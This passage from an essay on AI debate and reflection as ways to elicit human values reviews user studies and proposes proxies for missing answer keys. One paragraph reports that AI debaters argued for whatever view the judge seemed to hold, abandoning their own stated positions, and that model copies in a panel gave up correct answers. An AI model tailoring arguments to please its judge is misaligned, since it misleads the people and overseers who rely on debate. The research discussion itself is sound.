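They tested it with 15 students, five of whom used it to decide how an AI assistant should respond to a controversial request. These five ranked four sample responses and described the ideal one, then explored the system for about 35 minutes and revised their descriptions. Two changed their ideal response. One had wanted the assistant to refuse to polish an essay that called colonisation a blessing for indigenous people. He considered allowing it as a class exercise, then decided that people would use that as a loophole and went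 back to wanting a refusal. Three of the five became more confident and two became less confident. One of those two said she was less confident because she had "gotten more clarity".

Ye and colleagues chose to rely on the participants' own remarks instead of judging the revisions against an outside standard. This measured whether the students endorsed their revisions, but not whether the revisions were correct or whether the students would have said the same a month later. Everyone also used the new system second, so some of the changes may have come from an extra half hour of thought. One student who used the system to write a philosophy essay worried about "abdicating my inquiry" to its structure, though she found it helpful in the end.

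Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowd workers to examine their own standpoint. The workers rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a job and one for a beauty product. They marked the passages that had influenced them and explained how their gender, class, ethnicity or other background had affected their reading. One woman first rated the job advertisement as very fair. On reflection, she noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly.

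That looks like an improvement, because she had missed something in the text that she cared about. But the study can't show how often this happened or whether the new views lasted, since Arzberger and colleagues were studying how people reason and didn't measure correctness or stability. Some workers found the questions painful, and others wrote only a word or two. A developer who asks everyone to reflect may therefore get better answers from some people and less effort from others.

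### From facts to values

A developer who had the correct answers to questions about values would train a system on them directly and wouldn't need debate. Irving and Askell acknowledge that debate is therefore most useful where nobody has the answers, which is also where nobody can measure whether it worked. They propose starting with questions that experimenters can check and moving gradually towards questions about values. At some point, experimenters will no longer have correct answers to check the results against and will have to rely on an argument instead.

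One could argue that debate should correct many wrong answers about preferences, because many of them come from wrong beliefs about facts, and debate helps people judge facts they couldn't have judged alone. The argument is convincing in the passport example. The traveller already knows that she doesn't want to be turned away at the airport, so Red only has to tell her that she will be.

The case for debate is less convincing once the facts are settled. Suppose the passport will arrive in time, and Red and Blue both describe the trips accurately. Red talks about the silence of the glaciers and Blue about swimming before breakfast. Neither has a lie to expose, so the traveller will choose whichever description moves her more. The debate may have created a preference she didn't have before, and if she already had one, nothing guarantees that the better speaker argued for it.

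The debaters may also adapt to the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), much of the team behind the 2026 experiment had AI systems debate subjective questions. When the systems could tell what the judge was likely to think, they tended to argue for that view instead of the one they had expressed beforehand. In debates where the two sides took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. The 2025 experiment measured which arguments were persuasive, but it couldn't determine which deserved to be, because the questions were subjective.

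We also can't assume that a skill carries over from one subject to another. Carro and colleagues tested a smaller change, between two questions on the same subject. After a debate about one claim, participants answered a different question. For example, someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners once existed might recognise that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Participants were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it, and the later result was not significantly better than guessing. Experimenters can't yet show that the benefit of debate carries over between two facts about aircraft, so they have little basis for assuming that it carries over from aircraft to how someone should spend her retirement.

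### Substitutes for an answer key

Without correct answers to compare with, a developer can look for signs that usually accompany them, such as a person giving the same answer months later. This would catch many answers that came from persuasion, since most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after a conversation with an AI had gone when they surveyed people again. But a wrong answer can also stay the same for decades if it rests on a false belief that nobody corrects. Suppose a man had a rash as a child and has believed ever since that he is allergic to penicillin. For thirty years he tells every doctor that he would rather have a different drug. A simple test would show that he isn't allergic, and he would then choose penicillin because it works better for his infection.

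The test also penalizes people who change their answers for good reasons, as the traveller does when she hears about her passport. A developer should therefore ask people why they changed their minds, though they may not know.

Another sign is that the person endorses her answer after reflecting on it. Suppose a woman spends an hour discussing with an AI system whether to leave her job. It asks good questions about her health, ambitions and family. She decides to resign, then rereads the conversation and agrees with every step. But the system never mentioned that she would qualify for a much larger pension if she stayed another two months, and she would have waited had she known. Ye and colleagues suggest checking the steps that lead to an answer when nobody can check the answer itself. Every step in this conversation would pass that check, because the mistake was leaving out the pension.

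A developer can also check whether different methods agree. Suppose debate, amplification and guided reflection each pick the right house out of two 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be right 51.2% of the time and all three wrong only 0.8% of the time, so when they agree they are right in more than 98% of cases. But suppose they all rely on the same old flood map, which wrongly shows the house by the river as safe. If all three recommend that house because of the map, their agreement adds no evidence that it is safe.

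The problem is worse when AI systems share a model as well as a source. In tests with AI judges, Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from increasing panels from three judges to seven. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, copies in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models tended to do the opposite. A developer who wants to treat agreement as evidence therefore needs methods that use different information and different models, and preferably are judged by different people.

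People sometimes know one property of the correct answer without knowing the answer itself. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés, some with names that sounded White and some with names that sounded African American. Nobody knew which applicants an employer should call. But most people would agree that changing only the name shouldn't change the decision, so a method that makes decisions depend less on names improves them in at least that respect. Wrong decisions can easily meet this standard too, since an employer who calls nobody back treats every name equally.

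A developer can create a partial answer key by holding back a fact that most people would care about. She might ask 200 people to choose between two flats without mentioning that one has serious damp. Half choose alone, and half choose after hearing a debate between debaters who know about the damp. She then tells everyone about it and asks again. If the people who heard the debate keep their first choices and the others change theirs, the debate brought out the fact they needed. The experiment would be cheap, and the developer could repeat it with many kinds of missing fact. She could not use it to find out whether someone who knows about the damp, and still wants the flat for its harbour view, has made a mistake.
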